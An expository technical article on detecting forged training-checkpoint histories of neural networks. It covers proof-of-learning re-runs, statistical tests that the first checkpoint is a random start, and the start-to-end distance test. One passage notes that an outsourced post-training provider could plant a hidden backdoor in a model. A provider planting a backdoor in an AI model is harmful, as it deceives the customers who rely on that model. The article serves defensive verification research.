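# Detecting forged checkpoint histories of neural networks

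## What a checkpoint history is and what a verifier is asked to decide

A checkpoint history is an ordered series of saved copies of a neural network, from the start of training to the finished model. Whoever trained the network can present the series as evidence of having done so, but someone can also assemble such a series around a model that already exists. The party that presents the series is the trainer (research papers usually say "prover"), and the party that decides whether it is genuine is the verifier. A history is forged if it did not come from the training it describes.

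### Weights, steps and checkpoints

A neural network is a function with many adjustable numbers, called weights. ResNet-50, a standard image classifier, has about 23 million. *OPEN-1B* (Donaghy, Wilcox and colleagues, 2026) describes a language model with 1.61 billion, which is small by current standards. The weights sit in layers, but for comparing checkpoints it is simplest to put them all in one vector $W$. A network with $d$ weights is then a point in $d$-dimensional space, and training is a path through that space. The weight distance between two points on the path is the length of the difference between their vectors, $\lVert W - W' \rVert$.

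The path normally starts at random. Before training, the software draws every weight from a distribution centred on zero, typically uniform or Gaussian, with a spread that depends on how many neurons the layer connects. (Some runs start from an already trained model instead, and then the starting weights need a record of their own.)

From there the usual method is stochastic gradient descent, or SGD. At each step the software takes a small random batch of training examples, measures how wrong the network is on them (the loss), and computes the gradient, which is the direction in weight space in which the loss rises fastest. It then moves the weights a little way in the opposite direction:

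$$W_{t+1} = W_t - \eta \, \nabla \hat{\mathcal{L}}_t(W_t)$$

Here $\hat{\mathcal{L}}_t$ is the average loss over the batch at step $t$, and the learning rate $\eta$ scales the update. The formula depends on the past only through $W_t$, so anyone who has the weights at one step, the next batch and the settings can compute the next weights. Many modern optimisers, such as AdamW, also keep running averages of earlier gradients, so computing their next weights requires those averages too.

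Jia, Yaghini and colleagues (2021) introduced the idea of proving training in this way in *Proof-of-Learning*. They trained image classifiers on 50,000 pictures in batches of 128, which made 390 steps per epoch (one full pass through the training data). They trained for 200 epochs, or 78,000 steps.

A checkpoint is a copy of all of a network's weights at one moment, and the checkpoint interval $k$ is the number of training steps between two copies. A trainer doesn't need to save the weights at every step of a 78,000-step run. Saving once an epoch ($k = 390$) leaves about 200 checkpoints, and many trainers already do this so that they can resume a run that crashes. Donaghy and colleagues saved a checkpoint every 100 steps over a run of about 81,000. A longer interval reduces storage proportionally but gives the verifier less information, because the verifier sees only the net change in the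 weights between two checkpoints, not the path they took.

### What a training record contains

Checkpoints show where the weights were and leave out why they moved. A training record supplies the rest. In Jia and colleagues' version it holds:

- the checkpoints, in order;
- the indices of the training examples in every batch, step by step;
- a signature of those examples, meaning a short value computed from the data that no longer fits if anyone alters them;
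- the settings, which include the architecture, the loss function, the optimiser, the learning rate and the method of choosing the starting weights.

*Tools for Verifying Neural Models' Training Data* (Choi, Shavit and Duvenaud, 2023) adds the random seeds, and possibly software and hardware details, to make the run as repeatable as possible.

Chang, Jiang and colleagues (2025), in *Towards Understanding and Enhancing Security of Proof-of-Training for DNN Model Ownership Verification*, turn the list into a definition. The starting weights have to come from the stated method, and every pair of neighbouring checkpoints has to satisfy

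$$W_{i+1} = W_i + A_i(W_i, D_i) + z_i$$

where $i$ now counts checkpoints, $A_i$ is the claimed training procedure for that interval, $D_i$ is the data it used, and $z_i$ is noise from the hardware, no larger than some bound $B$. This is about as exact a statement of the verifier's question as the literature offers. Does each checkpoint follow from the one before it, by the claimed training on the claimed data, give or take a little noise?

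A verifier can evaluate that equation only with the training data, which trainers often have good reasons to keep private. *Provenance of Training without Training Data* (Liu, Li and colleagues, 2023) presents checks designed for that situation. With these checks, the verifier decides only whether the sequence has the properties that a path produced by SGD normally has, which is a weaker test than the equation.

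### Who needs the answer

The original use of a checkpoint history is to settle disputes over ownership. Someone steals or copies a model's weights, two parties claim to have trained the model, and a court or patent office has to choose between them. Both parties have the same weights, so the weights can't show who trained the model, but only one party should have a history of producing them. In such a dispute the verifier may have two rival records to compare, which is arguably easier than judging one record alone.

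Su, Yao and colleagues (2026), in *OVIG*, consider companies that pay a provider for post-training, the further training of an existing model on the customer's own data. The provider could save money by dropping part of each batch, reusing out-of-date gradients or computing at lower precision than agreed. It could also plant a backdoor, a hidden behaviour triggered by particular inputs, which ordinary benchmark tests may well miss. The customer has an advantage over a court because it specified the starting weights, data and settings before the work began.

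Regulators want to know what data a model learned from. Choi and colleagues point out that if the training data included texts on writing cyber-exploits, an auditor would know which capabilities to probe. They also consider rival governments, which may want to agree on limits to AI systems without trusting each other's word. The question in these cases is what data the developer used, since nobody doubts that the developer trained the model.

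Readers of research papers are in a similar position, since they can seldom afford to repeat an expensive training run. *Training Witnesses* (Liu and Sharma, 2026) argues that the trainer should bear the burden of proof.

### The forger, and why cost is part of the definition

In an ownership dispute, the forger usually has the finished weights but did not do the training. Papers differ on what else they assume the forger has. Jia and colleagues assume the forger also has the architecture, the settings and the complete training data, and lacks only the randomness of the original run: its starting weights, batch order, seeds and hardware noise. Chang and colleagues assume the forger has the seed as well. Xie, Gai and colleagues (2024), in *A2-DIDM*, assume a much weaker forger, who has neither the genuine checkpoints nor the original data and uses similar data, little of it correctly labelled.

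Chang and colleagues object to this last kind of assumption because honest trainers often use public datasets. The objection seems right, since a check that stops only forgers who lack the data deserves less trust when the data are public.

A forger with no limit on effort always wins. In principle such a forger could search through every possible record that ends in the target weights, and the genuine one would be among them. As Chang and colleagues point out, the victory would be worthless, since training a model honestly would have cost far less. Nothing so extravagant is needed either. Anyone with the data and the settings can do the training over again, and Jia and colleagues call the result an "honest spoof" and make no attempt to prevent it. Their target is the "dishonest spoof", a record that passes verification and costs less to produce than the training did:

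$$\mathbb{E}[C_{\text{forger}}] < \mathbb{E}[C_{\text{trainer}}]$$

$C$ is the amount of computation and storage used, and $\mathbb{E}$ denotes its average, since the amount varies from run to run. Chang and colleagues use a simpler measure, running time on a fixed machine.

No scheme could count as secure without this condition. Under it, a check succeeds if forging a history takes at least as much computation as the training it imitates, even though forgery remains possible. Jia and colleagues also require that checking a record take no more computation on average than the training, and ideally much less.

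The verifier never observes how much computation went into a record, because it receives only a set of files, and nothing in them shows how long they took to make. The condition on computation is therefore a claim about the scheme as a whole, that no method requiring little computation can produce files that pass. Jia and colleagues argued that forging a record takes at least as much work as training, but other researchers have since shown that records forged with less work can pass their check.

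The condition also fits the regulator's problem badly. A developer who used forbidden data has already paid for the training, holds the genuine checkpoints, and may be willing to spend a good deal more to hide what happened. Choi and colleagues therefore drop this condition and ask for protection against any computationally feasible forgery. They require the verifier, with high probability, to accept a truthful record and reject a false one, but they say their own methods are heuristics that are not proven to meet this requirement.

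### Why repeating the training does not settle it

For large models, rerunning the claimed training to see whether it produces the same weights is too expensive to be a routine test. Choi and colleagues remark that a government verifier would have to spend as much on computing as all the developers combined. Even with unlimited money, a verifier would get different weights on ordinary hardware.

The cause is rounding. Computers store weights with a fixed number of digits and round after nearly every operation, so the result of a long sum depends on the order of the additions. The common 32-bit format keeps 24 binary digits, so 16,777,216 + 1 rounds back to 16,777,216, and adding another 1 changes nothing. Adding the two 1s together first, and then adding the resulting 2 to 16,777,216, gives 16,777,218.

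Training consists largely of long sums, and graphics processors (GPUs) split each one into thousands of pieces that they add in parallel. The split depends on the chip, the number of chips and the routine the software uses. Rhyner, Gao and colleagues (2026) explain in *CertiSum* that some software chooses its routines by timing them at run time, and that some routines add partial results in whatever order the processor's threads run, so the order can change between two runs on one machine. Results also differ between makes of chip. Donaghy and colleagues note that a chip may round once or twice when it multiplies two numbers and adds a third, and that the same seed yields different random numbers on different platforms. According to *INT8 Quantization Makes ARM Edge Inference Dispatch-Invariant* (2026), NVIDIA does not guarantee bit-for-bit agreement across chip architectures in its documentation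 for cuDNN, its library of neural-network routines.

Each discrepancy is tiny, but discrepancies can accumulate because every training step starts from the result of the last one. Jia and colleagues measured this by repeating the training of ResNet-20, a small image classifier, with the same starting weights, batches and settings. They compared the differences with a reference distance, which is the distance between the weights of two models trained separately with the same method from different starts. When they recomputed single steps from the recorded weights, the result was off by about 0.001 of the reference distance. When they repeated the whole run, it was off by 0.955, almost as far from the original as an unrelated model would be. Switching on the software's "deterministic" mode reduced this to 0.569, but it slowed training and lowered accuracy by more than a percentage point. For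 the larger ResNet-50, the mode didn't reduce the difference.

The drift seems to depend on the kind of network. Xin (2026), in *MoE Pretraining*, ran 80 training runs of small language models and compared the models' predictions rather than their weights, so the figures are not directly comparable with those above. Some were mixture-of-experts models, in which a component called the router sends each piece of text to a few of many sub-networks. For these, changing a single weight by the smallest amount the number format allows changed the final predictions about 80% as much as a new random seed would have. Changing only the layout (how the machines shared the work) had the same effect. Xin traces the drift to near-ties in the router, where a difference in the last digit is enough to send text to another sub-network. A dense model, which has no router, drifted only about 12% as far in 32-bit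 arithmetic and 58% in 16-bit. Changing the layout a tenth of the way through a run altered the final mixture-of-experts model substantially, but changing it 84% of the way through barely altered it.

Exact repetition is possible if the trainer plans for it. Srivastava, Arora and Boneh (2024), in *Optimistic Verifiable Training by Controlling Hardware Nondeterminism*, achieved it across three types of NVIDIA GPU by training at higher precision and passing on the rounding decisions. Donaghy and colleagues wrote a library of operations with one fixed order of addition, so that anyone can replay any step of their run on a home computer and get the same bits. Their software ran 5.2 to 6.8 times slower than a standard setup. Rhyner and colleagues reduced the extra time to between 12% and 60% for one 4-bit number format, at the larger input sizes they tested. In runs of 200 steps, their method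 gave identical results on AMD and NVIDIA chips. Large developers have begun to care about this too. *Taming Bitwise Behavior in GPU Kernels with Tensor Core* (2026) credits DeepSeek-V4 with a training system that is deterministic from end to end. However, a system that is deterministic on the developer's machines may still give different results on a verifier's.

None of this helps verify a record of an ordinary run, because a verifier cannot impose an order of additions after the fact, so every check of such a record has to be approximate. The verifier may recompute a short stretch of training and accept it if the re-run error, the distance between the recorded checkpoint and the recomputed one, stays within a set tolerance. Or the verifier may check whether the distances among the checkpoints are plausible, without recomputing any training. Both approaches need a threshold loose enough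 to allow for the noise in honest runs, and a forger can exploit the same margin.

Most of the checks come from three lines of work. In Proof-of-Learning, by Jia and colleagues, the verifier re-runs selected stretches of the training and compares the results with the recorded checkpoints. Provenance of training, by Liu and colleagues, tests the checkpoints for six properties that a genuine sequence should have, without using the training data. A2-DIDM, by Xie and colleagues, applies distance and distribution checks to checkpoints that the verifier never sees. The verifier relies instead on a cryptographic proof that the checkpoints pass.

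## Checking that the first checkpoint is a fresh random start

If a verifier accepted any first checkpoint, forging a history would take almost no effort. Choi and colleagues give the extreme case, a record in which training begins at the final weights. A less blatant record could start from a stolen model and show a few further steps of training. The trainer would claim that the starting weights were a lucky random draw, and a verifier who recomputed the steps would find no errors because the trainer really ran them.

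Jia and colleagues accept starting weights only if the trainer drew them at random by a known method (a cold start) or took them from an existing model with its own verified training record (a warm start). Chang and colleagues adopt the same rule and call every other start dishonest. A stolen model presented as a random start breaks the rule because it doesn't look random and has no earlier record. The verifier needs a statistical test to check a cold start and the earlier record to check a warm start.

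### The Kolmogorov–Smirnov test

A layer usually has thousands of weights, and together they should follow the distribution that the trainer's stated method prescribes. A single weight provides very little evidence, because a value such as 0.03 is unremarkable under almost any method of choosing weights.

The verifier can work out that distribution from the architecture. Kaiming initialisation, for example, gives each weight a variance of $2/n_{\text{in}}$, where $n_{\text{in}}$ is the number of inputs to a neuron in that layer. With 576 inputs, the standard deviation should be about 0.059. Xavier initialisation uses $2/(n_{\text{in}} + n_{\text{out}})$, where $n_{\text{out}}$ is the number of outputs. Jia and colleagues require the trainer to pick a method from a public list fixed in advance. Without the list, a trainer could invent a method to fit whatever starting weights it wanted.

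To compare the weights with the prescribed distribution, Jia and colleagues use the Kolmogorov–Smirnov test, or KS test. Its statistic, as *One RNG to Rule Them All* (2026) defines it, is the largest gap between two cumulative distributions:

$$D_n = \max_x \left| F_n(x) - F(x) \right|$$

$F_n(x)$ is the fraction of the layer's $n$ weights that are no larger than $x$, and $F(x)$ is the fraction expected under the prescribed distribution. Suppose the trainer claims to have drawn the weights uniformly between −0.1 and 0.1, and a toy layer has the five weights −0.08, −0.03, 0.01, 0.02 and 0.09. Four of the five are no larger than 0.02, so $F_n(0.02) = 0.8$, while the uniform distribution gives $F(0.02) = 0.6$. This gap of 0.2 is the largest for any $x$, so $D_5 = 0.2$.

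Even an honest draw leaves some gap, so the verifier needs a threshold for rejection. *Recommendations on Statistical Randomness Test Batteries for Cryptographic Purposes*, a 2024 guide to such tests, describes the usual procedure. The verifier chooses a significance level $\alpha$ (the probability of rejecting an honest draw), looks up the matching critical value, and rejects if $D_n$ exceeds it. Equivalently, the verifier can compute a p-value, the probability that an honest draw would produce a gap at least this large, and reject if it is below $\alpha$. Jia and colleagues set $\alpha$ at 0.01. For five weights the critical value is then 0.67, so the toy layer passes easily, but almost any other five weights would pass too. For large layers the critical value is about $1.63/\sqrt{n}$, so the test rejects even small gaps.

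The verifier can check some parameters without statistical tests. Biases, the constants that a network adds to each neuron's input, often start at exactly zero, and when they do, the verifier can check that every bias in the first checkpoint is zero.

Jia and colleagues run the test once on each layer and reject the record if any layer fails. Each extra layer gives an honest trainer another chance to fail by bad luck. With 50 independent layers and $\alpha = 0.01$, the probability that an honest start fails on at least one layer is $1 - 0.99^{50}$, or about 40%. The standard remedy is the Bonferroni correction, which divides $\alpha$ by the number of tests. With 50 layers, the verifier then rejects the record if any layer has a p-value below 0.0002, and an honest trainer's overall risk of rejection is at most 1%.

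Jia and colleagues recommend the correction only when the layers are not initialized independently. That seems to be a mistake, since the 40% figure is for independent layers. The correction also makes the test only slightly less sensitive for large layers. It raises the critical value from about $1.63/\sqrt{n}$ to $2.15/\sqrt{n}$, which is still small when $n$ is in the thousands or millions.

### How quickly training shows up

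Jia and colleagues applied the KS test to the weights after each of the first few updates to see how much training could go undetected in a supposedly random start. They used two standard sets of small images, CIFAR-10 (ten classes) and CIFAR-100 (a hundred classes).

| Network and data | Updates before the test rejected the weights | Accuracy at that point | Accuracy of random guessing |
|---|---|---|---|
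| ResNet-20, CIFAR-10 | 7 on average | 10.5% | 10% |
| ResNet-50, CIFAR-100 | 1 | 1.1% | 1% |

The test rejected the weights before the networks had learned anything useful, which rules out the lucky start. A model worth stealing has gone through thousands of updates. These results come from the uncorrected test, but the lowest p-value among the layers fell almost to zero within a few steps, so a Bonferroni correction would probably have delayed the rejections only slightly.

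The size of the layers probably explains much of this sensitivity. The largest layers of ResNet-20 have 36,864 weights, for which the critical gap is about 0.0085. The largest layers of ResNet-50 have about 2.4 million, for which it is about 0.0011. If one of these ResNet-50 layers started out Gaussian, training would need to change the spread of its weights by only about half a percent to reach that gap.

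The test is sensitive enough that an honest trainer can also fail it. The trainer has to save the first checkpoint before the first update, because one saved even a few steps later may fail. Faulty software is another risk. *One RNG to Rule Them All* warns that errors in the code that turns raw random numbers into a desired distribution can distort the result. A failed test therefore shows that the weights do not follow the stated distribution, but the verifier still has to find out why.

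Jia and colleagues also tested the first checkpoints of 50-step forged histories. For ResNet-50, the average p-value was below $10^{-12}$. For ResNet-20, the average was 0.044, above the 0.01 threshold, but the lowest was around $10^{-28}$. A verifier who checked only the average would have accepted some of these starts, so the rule of rejecting a record if any single layer fails matters in practice.

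The KS test, however, uses only the values of the weights and ignores their positions in the layer. Sorting a layer's weights in ascending order would leave $D_n$ unchanged, even though a genuine random initialization would almost never produce that order. The verifier needs a separate check to detect patterns in the arrangement.

### The distribution and independence checks of A2-DIDM

A2-DIDM, the scheme by Xie and colleagues, requires the first checkpoint to pass two checks, one on its values and one on their arrangement.

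For the values, Xie and colleagues follow Liu and colleagues in comparing each layer with a two-component Gaussian mixture, a distribution made by adding two bell curves in fixed proportions. They measure the difference by the earth mover's distance. If one pictures the two distributions as piles of earth, this is the least work needed to reshape one pile into the other, counting both how much earth moves and how far. For single numbers such as weights, it equals the total area between the two cumulative distributions:

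$$\text{EMD}(F, G) = \int \left| F(x) - G(x) \right| dx$$

The KS statistic records the largest gap between the curves, whereas the earth mover's distance adds up all the gaps. Many small deviations can therefore produce a large distance even if no single gap stands out. The distance has two drawbacks for a verifier. It is in the same units as the weights, so a layer with a wider spread tends to give a larger distance. It also has no ready-made table of critical values, so someone has to choose the threshold by measuring the distance on honest starts.

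The two-component mixture is also a little awkward as a target because it includes a single bell curve as a special case but not a uniform distribution, which is just as common a start. A genuine uniform start will always be some distance from the target, and the threshold has to allow for that.

For the arrangement, Xie and colleagues require that the weights have zero covariance, meaning that no two of them tend to rise and fall together. They test this with principal component analysis, or PCA, which treats a group of weights as a table of numbers and finds the direction along which its rows vary most. If $\lambda_1$ is the variance along that direction and $\lambda_1, \lambda_2, \dots$ are the variances along all the directions, the check uses the largest direction's share of the total:

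$$r = \frac{\lambda_1}{\sum_i \lambda_i}$$

Independent weights have no preferred direction, so the variance spreads fairly evenly and $r$ is small. Training tends to create patterns that many weights share, which raises $r$. How small $r$ should be depends on the shape of the layer. If a table has only six directions, $r$ can't be below one sixth, even for random weights. Zero covariance is a weaker condition than independence because it rules out only straight-line relationships between weights.

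Xie and colleagues tested the checks on honest histories and three kinds of forged history, using image, speech and text classifiers. In one kind of forgery the first checkpoint was not a random draw, while another typically began from a valid random start. The table lists the earth mover's distance, then the PCA share, for three of the networks.

| Network and data | Honest start | Forged, start not random | Forged, valid random start |
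|---|---|---|---|
| LeNet, CIFAR-100 | 0.015 / 0.256 | 0.159 / 0.387 | 0.008 / 0.296 |
| VGG-16, CIFAR-10 | 0.009 / 0.137 | 0.174 / 0.142 | 0.005 / 0.133 |
| DPCNN, Yahoo Answers (text) | 0.002 / 0.149 | 0.008 / 0.146 | 0.003 / 0.148 |

The earth mover's distance distinguished random from non-random starts better than the PCA share did. On the two image classifiers, the distance was more than ten times as large for the non-random starts as for the random ones. The PCA share separated them clearly on LeNet, barely on VGG-16 and not at all on the text classifier. Xie and colleagues also found that the PCA share separated them poorly in repeated runs with ResNet-18 on CIFAR-10, where the distance still worked.

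Together, the two checks caught the non-random starts on every dataset, but they did much worse on the other forgeries. Without the rest of A2-DIDM, they passed every honest history but also 29.2% of the forged ones. The experiment had equal numbers of each kind of forgery, so if the checks caught every non-random start, they must have passed about 44% of the other forgeries.

Some of the successes are doubtful too. The PCA check flagged the forged LeNet history in the last column, which had a share of 0.296, compared with 0.256 for the honest start. If that history did begin from a valid random draw, the check didn't detect a bad start. It flagged the history either by luck or because the threshold was tight enough to reject some honest draws as well. Every honest history in the experiment passed, but a verifier would want a larger sample before relying on margins like these.

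### Warm starts and chains of earlier records

None of these tests applies to a warm start, because trained weights are not supposed to look random. Jia and colleagues acknowledge that warm starts are the usual case, since developers commonly take a model that already does well on one dataset and train it further on another. Sometimes the verifier knows the starting weights beforehand. In the outsourced post-training that Su and colleagues describe, for example, the customer specifies them, so the verifier only has to check that the first checkpoint matches.

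In an ownership dispute, the verifier has only the trainer's claim about where the starting weights came from. Jia and colleagues therefore ask for a previously published training record of the starting model. If that model also had a warm start, it needs an earlier record, and so on back to a cold start that the KS test can check. They call this a chain of trust. Someone who builds on a stolen model would have to supply a record for it, and the genuine record belongs to the real owner.

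The trouble with long chains is that the verifier may reject an honest record by mistake, and every record in the chain has to pass. If the verifier accepts the $j$-th honest record with probability $p_j$, it accepts a chain of $m$ honest records with probability

$$P(\text{chain accepted}) = p_1 \, p_2 \cdots p_m$$

If each record has a 99% chance of passing, a chain of ten passes about 90% of the time. At 95%, it passes only 60% of the time. Jia and colleagues list this as a limitation of their method and leave its practical effect to later research, since nobody was yet using such chains.

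The problem may be smaller than the formula suggests, because Jia and colleagues have the verifier keep a list of the records it has accepted, where it can look up a known starting model. A widely used base model would have to pass only once, and every later chain could rely on that result. But wrongly accepting a forged record would do more harm, because the verifier would then rely on that record when checking every model built on it.

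A more practical obstacle is that many developers release only a model's final weights. A company that fine-tunes such a model has no record of the earlier training, so its history fails a strict reading of the rule even if it documented its own work honestly and carefully. A verifier could reasonably make an exception for a public model whose origin nobody disputes, and judge only the training that came after it. The company could then claim credit for that training, but not for the base model.

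### A random start need not be the start of this run

The tests for a cold start are easy to pass by running a standard initialisation routine, which takes seconds at most for a small network. The resulting weights really are random, so each layer passes the KS test 99% of the time at $\alpha = 0.01$. But the verifier wants to know whether the training that produced the final model began from these weights, and their distribution contains no information about that.

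In the VGG-16 results above, the forged history with a valid random start had an earth mover's distance of 0.005 and a PCA share of 0.133, both slightly better than the honest history's 0.009 and 0.137. A stricter threshold would not help, because it would reject the honest start before the forged one.

Chang and colleagues regard a first checkpoint that is not a fresh random start as a weak attack that existing checks can detect, and they assume that every forged record they study starts honestly. Choi and colleagues, however, consider statistical tests of randomness too loose to stop a forger from exploiting the choice of starting weights, and they cite published forgeries that did so.

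Tests for whether the first checkpoint looks random are worth running, since they take little computation and rule out a stolen model presented as a random initialization. But a checkpoint could pass them and still consist of random weights with no connection to the run that produced the final model. To rule that out, the verifier has to compare the first checkpoint with the last, or have required the trainer to commit to a random seed before training began.

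## Comparing the first checkpoint with the last

A network's final weights usually keep a trace of the random weights it started from. The trace may be undetectable in any single weight, but over a million weights it makes the true start measurably closer to the final weights than an unrelated random start would be. The start-to-end test therefore compares the weight distance between the first and last checkpoints with the distances from the last checkpoint to fresh random starts. It flags the history if the claimed start is not clearly closer than the random ones.

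### The test in A2-DIDM

Xie and colleagues include the start-to-end test among the checks in A2-DIDM. They call it "continuity of weight checkpoint distance", which is a confusing name, since the test ignores every checkpoint between the first and the last. It has four steps:

1. Draw a set of fresh random starts by the initialisation method that the trainer claims to have used.
2. Measure the weight distance from each of them to the final weights $W_T$.
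3. Compute the mean $\mu$ and the standard deviation $s$ of these distances.
4. Accept the claimed start $W_0$ only if it is at least five standard deviations closer than the mean:

$$\lVert W_T - W_0 \rVert \le \mu - 5s$$

The squared distance is a sum over all the weights, so for random starts it is close to normally distributed. A normal variable falls five or more standard deviations below its mean about once in 3.5 million draws, so Xie and colleagues estimate the chance that an unrelated start passes at about $10^{-7}$.

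That figure assumes the verifier knows the mean and standard deviation exactly. If it estimates them from ten fresh starts, the chance rises to about 1 in 2,000, and with a hundred it is about 1 in 700,000. The verifier should therefore draw many starts, which takes little computation because none of them has to be trained.

The threshold of five limits how often an unrelated first checkpoint passes, but not how often a genuine one fails. That failure rate depends on how much of the first checkpoint remains after training.

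### Why the true start lies closer

Xie and colleagues explain the test by saying that the distance from the real start builds up step by step along a single path, and that an independent random start does not lie on that path. This is a reasonable intuition, but it doesn't tell the verifier how much closer the true start should be, or when the test will stop working. A simple model of the final weights answers both questions:

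$$W_T = a W_0 + U$$

Here $a$ is the share of the starting weights that survives, and $U$ is everything that training added. Suppose that the network has $d$ weights, that the trainer drew each of them independently with mean zero and variance $\sigma^2$, and that $U$ is uncorrelated with $W_0$. The squared length of the start is then about $d\sigma^2$, and the squared distance from the true start to the end is

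$$\lVert W_T - W_0 \rVert^2 \approx (1-a)^2 d\sigma^2 + \lVert U \rVert^2$$

An independent start $R$ has the same length as $W_0$ on average, but no overlap with the final weights, so

$$\lVert W_T - R \rVert^2 \approx \lVert W_T \rVert^2 + d\sigma^2 \approx (1 + a^2)\, d\sigma^2 + \lVert U \rVert^2$$

Subtracting the first from the second leaves $2a\,d\sigma^2$. The independent start is further away by that amount, however far the training moved the weights.

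The verifier also needs to know how much the squared distance varies from one independent start to another. For Gaussian weights, its standard deviation is

$$\sqrt{2d\sigma^4 + 4\sigma^2 \lVert W_T \rVert^2}$$

The first term comes from random variation in the length of $R$, and the second from accidental alignment between $R$ and the final weights.

The table uses invented numbers for a network with a million weights, $\sigma = 0.05$ and $\lVert U \rVert^2 = 2{,}000$. It compares a run in which half of the start remains with one in which 0.5% remains.

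| | $a = 0.5$ | $a = 0.005$ |
|---|---|---|
| Squared distance, true start | 2,625 | 4,475 |
| Squared distance, independent start | 5,125 | 4,500 |
| Gap | 2,500 | 25 |
| Standard deviation | 6.2 | 5.7 |
| Gap in standard deviations | about 400 | about 4.4 |

The genuine start passes by a very wide margin in the first run but fails in the second. The second run's score of 4.4 is an average. Accidental alignment moves a genuine start's score by about one standard deviation either way, so roughly one in four would narrowly pass. Xie and colleagues use plain distances instead of squared ones, which changes the first score to about 470 and leaves the second at 4.4.

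The score also depends on the size of the network. If the final weights have about the same length as the starting weights, the gap is about $0.8\,a\sqrt{d}$ standard deviations. To score five, an honest start therefore needs

$$a \gtrsim \frac{6}{\sqrt{d}}$$

This is about 0.6% for a million weights, 0.13% for ResNet-50's 23 million, and 0.015% for OPEN-1B's 1.61 billion. The test gets more sensitive as networks grow, which is unusual among checks on training records.

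In real networks, unlike in the model, the spread of the starting weights differs between layers, and the share that survives may differ too. The gap and the variance are therefore sums over layers. A verifier could also test each layer separately, which might detect a trace in one layer that noise from the others would hide. Biases and other weights that always start at a fixed value add the same amount to every distance, so they don't affect the comparison.

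### What the experiments found

Xie and colleagues also measured the distance between the first and last checkpoints of their honest and forged histories. They divided each distance by the number of weights in the network, so the figures are comparable only within a row.

| Network and data | Honest start | Forged, unrelated random start | Forged, start not random |
|---|---|---|---|
| LeNet, CIFAR-100 | 0.148 | 0.152 | 0.021 |
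| ResNet-18, CIFAR-10 | 0.035 | 0.035 | 0.003 |
| AlexNet, CIFAR-10 | 0.028 | 0.032 | 0.004 |
| VGG-16, CIFAR-10 | 0.025 | 0.028 | 0.003 |
| DPCNN, Yahoo Answers (text) | 0.026 | 0.159 | 0.020 |

The test flagged the unrelated random start in every row. On the text classifier, that start was six times as far from the final weights as the honest one. On ResNet-18, the two distances agree to three decimal places, but the test could still distinguish the two starts because the model has about 11 million weights. By the formula above, five standard deviations are then only about 0.1% of the distance, so a difference in the fifth decimal place can determine the result.

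The last column shows that a first checkpoint suspiciously close to the final weights easily passes the test, so the checks that examine only the first checkpoint have to catch it.

In the experiment with equal numbers of three kinds of forgery, every honest history passed the start-to-end test, but so did 66.9% of the forged ones. This is close to the two-thirds expected if the test catches forgeries with unrelated random starts and very little else. In the third kind of forgery, the first and last checkpoints are in fact related. Adding the checks on the start reduced the share of forgeries that passed to 19.8%, and adding a check on neighbouring checkpoints reduced it to zero.

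The test works well for its narrow purpose, at least on small classifiers. It is much less certain that honest trainers of other models would pass as reliably.

### How weight decay erases the start

Most developers of large models use weight decay, which shrinks all the weights slightly at every step to stop them growing needlessly large. In AdamW, each step multiplies the existing weights by $1 - \eta_t \lambda$, where $\eta_t$ is the learning rate at that step and $\lambda$ is the decay setting, and then adds the new update. *How to set AdamW's weight decay* (2024) describes the resulting weights as a moving average of the updates, in which old contributions fade exponentially. The starting weights fade in the same way:

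$$a \approx \prod_t (1 - \eta_t \lambda) \approx \exp\Big(-\lambda \sum_t \eta_t\Big)$$

According to *Straight to Zero* (2025), developers of language models typically set $\lambda$ to 0.1, and $1/(\eta\lambda)$ gives a rough timescale for the fading. At a learning rate of 0.0003, that timescale is about 33,000 steps. After 100,000 steps $a$ is about 0.05, and after 500,000 it is about 0.0000003, too small for any distance test to detect.

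The learning rate seldom stays constant, however. *Power Lines* (2025) uses a common schedule in which the rate rises steadily for the first 10% of the steps and then falls steadily to zero. The average is half the peak, so with a peak of 0.0003 the exponent halves too:

| Training steps | $a$ at a constant rate | $a$ with the rising and falling rate |
|---|---|---|
| 100,000 | 0.05 | 0.22 |
| 500,000 | 0.0000003 | 0.0006 |

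For a model with 1.61 billion weights, a share of 0.0006 is still enough to pass. But a larger model helps only to a limited extent, because the required share falls in inverse proportion to the square root of the number of weights, while the actual share falls exponentially with the number of steps. At the constant rate, a genuine first checkpoint would begin to fail after about 170,000 steps for a network with a million weights, and after about 290,000 for one 1,610 times as large.

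These figures count only the part of the initial weights $W_0$ that survives directly. The updates $U$ also depend on $W_0$, which influences the features each neuron learns, so $U$ and $W_0$ are probably at least slightly correlated. The real overlap could therefore be larger or smaller than the formula predicts. A verifier can estimate it from the two checkpoints by computing $W_0 \cdot W_T / \lVert W_0 \rVert^2$.

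Other parts of the training method can also erase some traces of the initial weights. In *Do Deep Networks Forget Initialization?*, Das, Beneventano and colleagues (2026) trained small ResNets on CIFAR-10 in more than 6,250 runs. They scaled the random initial weights by factors from 0.1 to 2.5 and measured how much the final accuracy depended on the factor. With plain SGD at a low learning rate and batches of 128, accuracy differed by 26.5 percentage points between the best and worst factors, and training for 5,000 epochs instead of 300 barely changed the gap. With Adam, the gap was only 4.3 points, even without weight decay.

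Das and colleagues measured whether a trained network retains information about how large its starting weights were, but the start-to-end test depends on whether it retains information about their individual values. A network could easily lose the first kind of information and keep the second, so their result does not show that the test fails for every model trained with Adam.

Their results on decay do fit the formula. When they added decay to SGD, the outcome depended on the sum $\lambda \sum_t \eta_t$. Accuracy still varied by 17.4 points when the sum was about 0.94 ($a = 0.39$), but by less than one point when it was 4.7 ($a = 0.009$).

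The result for a well-tuned standard recipe is more worrying for an honest trainer. SGD with a learning rate of 0.1, momentum of 0.9 and weight decay of 0.0005 gave the best accuracy in the study, 94.2%, but the dependence on the starting scale vanished. Momentum carries part of each update into later steps, and at 0.9 it multiplies the total effect of the decay by about ten. If the learning rate averages half its peak over the 200 epochs, less than a millionth of the starting weights remains directly in the final weights. Someone who trained an image classifier in this ordinary way might therefore be unable to pass the start-to-end test.

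### A published first checkpoint that was not the start

In some language models, the effect of weight decay can be isolated almost completely. A model stores a vector for every token (a word or piece of a word) in a large table, and developers often pad the table with extra rows to reach a convenient size. No text ever uses these rows, so only weight decay changes them during training. *Tracing Subliminal Learning Through Pretraining* (Tang, Anand and Paulo, 2026) compared the padding rows at step 1 with those at the end of training in variants of Pythia-160M, a small open language model. Apart from a change of scale, the rows were practically identical, with a cosine similarity above 0.999999997. Unrelated random rows would have a similarity close to zero.

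This gives a verifier a very strong link between the start and end of a run. It holds however long training lasts, unless the weights shrink below what the number format can represent. The verifier can also check whether the padding rows shrank as much as the claimed learning rates and decay setting predict. But many networks have no padding rows, and where they exist they make up a tiny part of the network, so a match is weak evidence about the rest of the first checkpoint.

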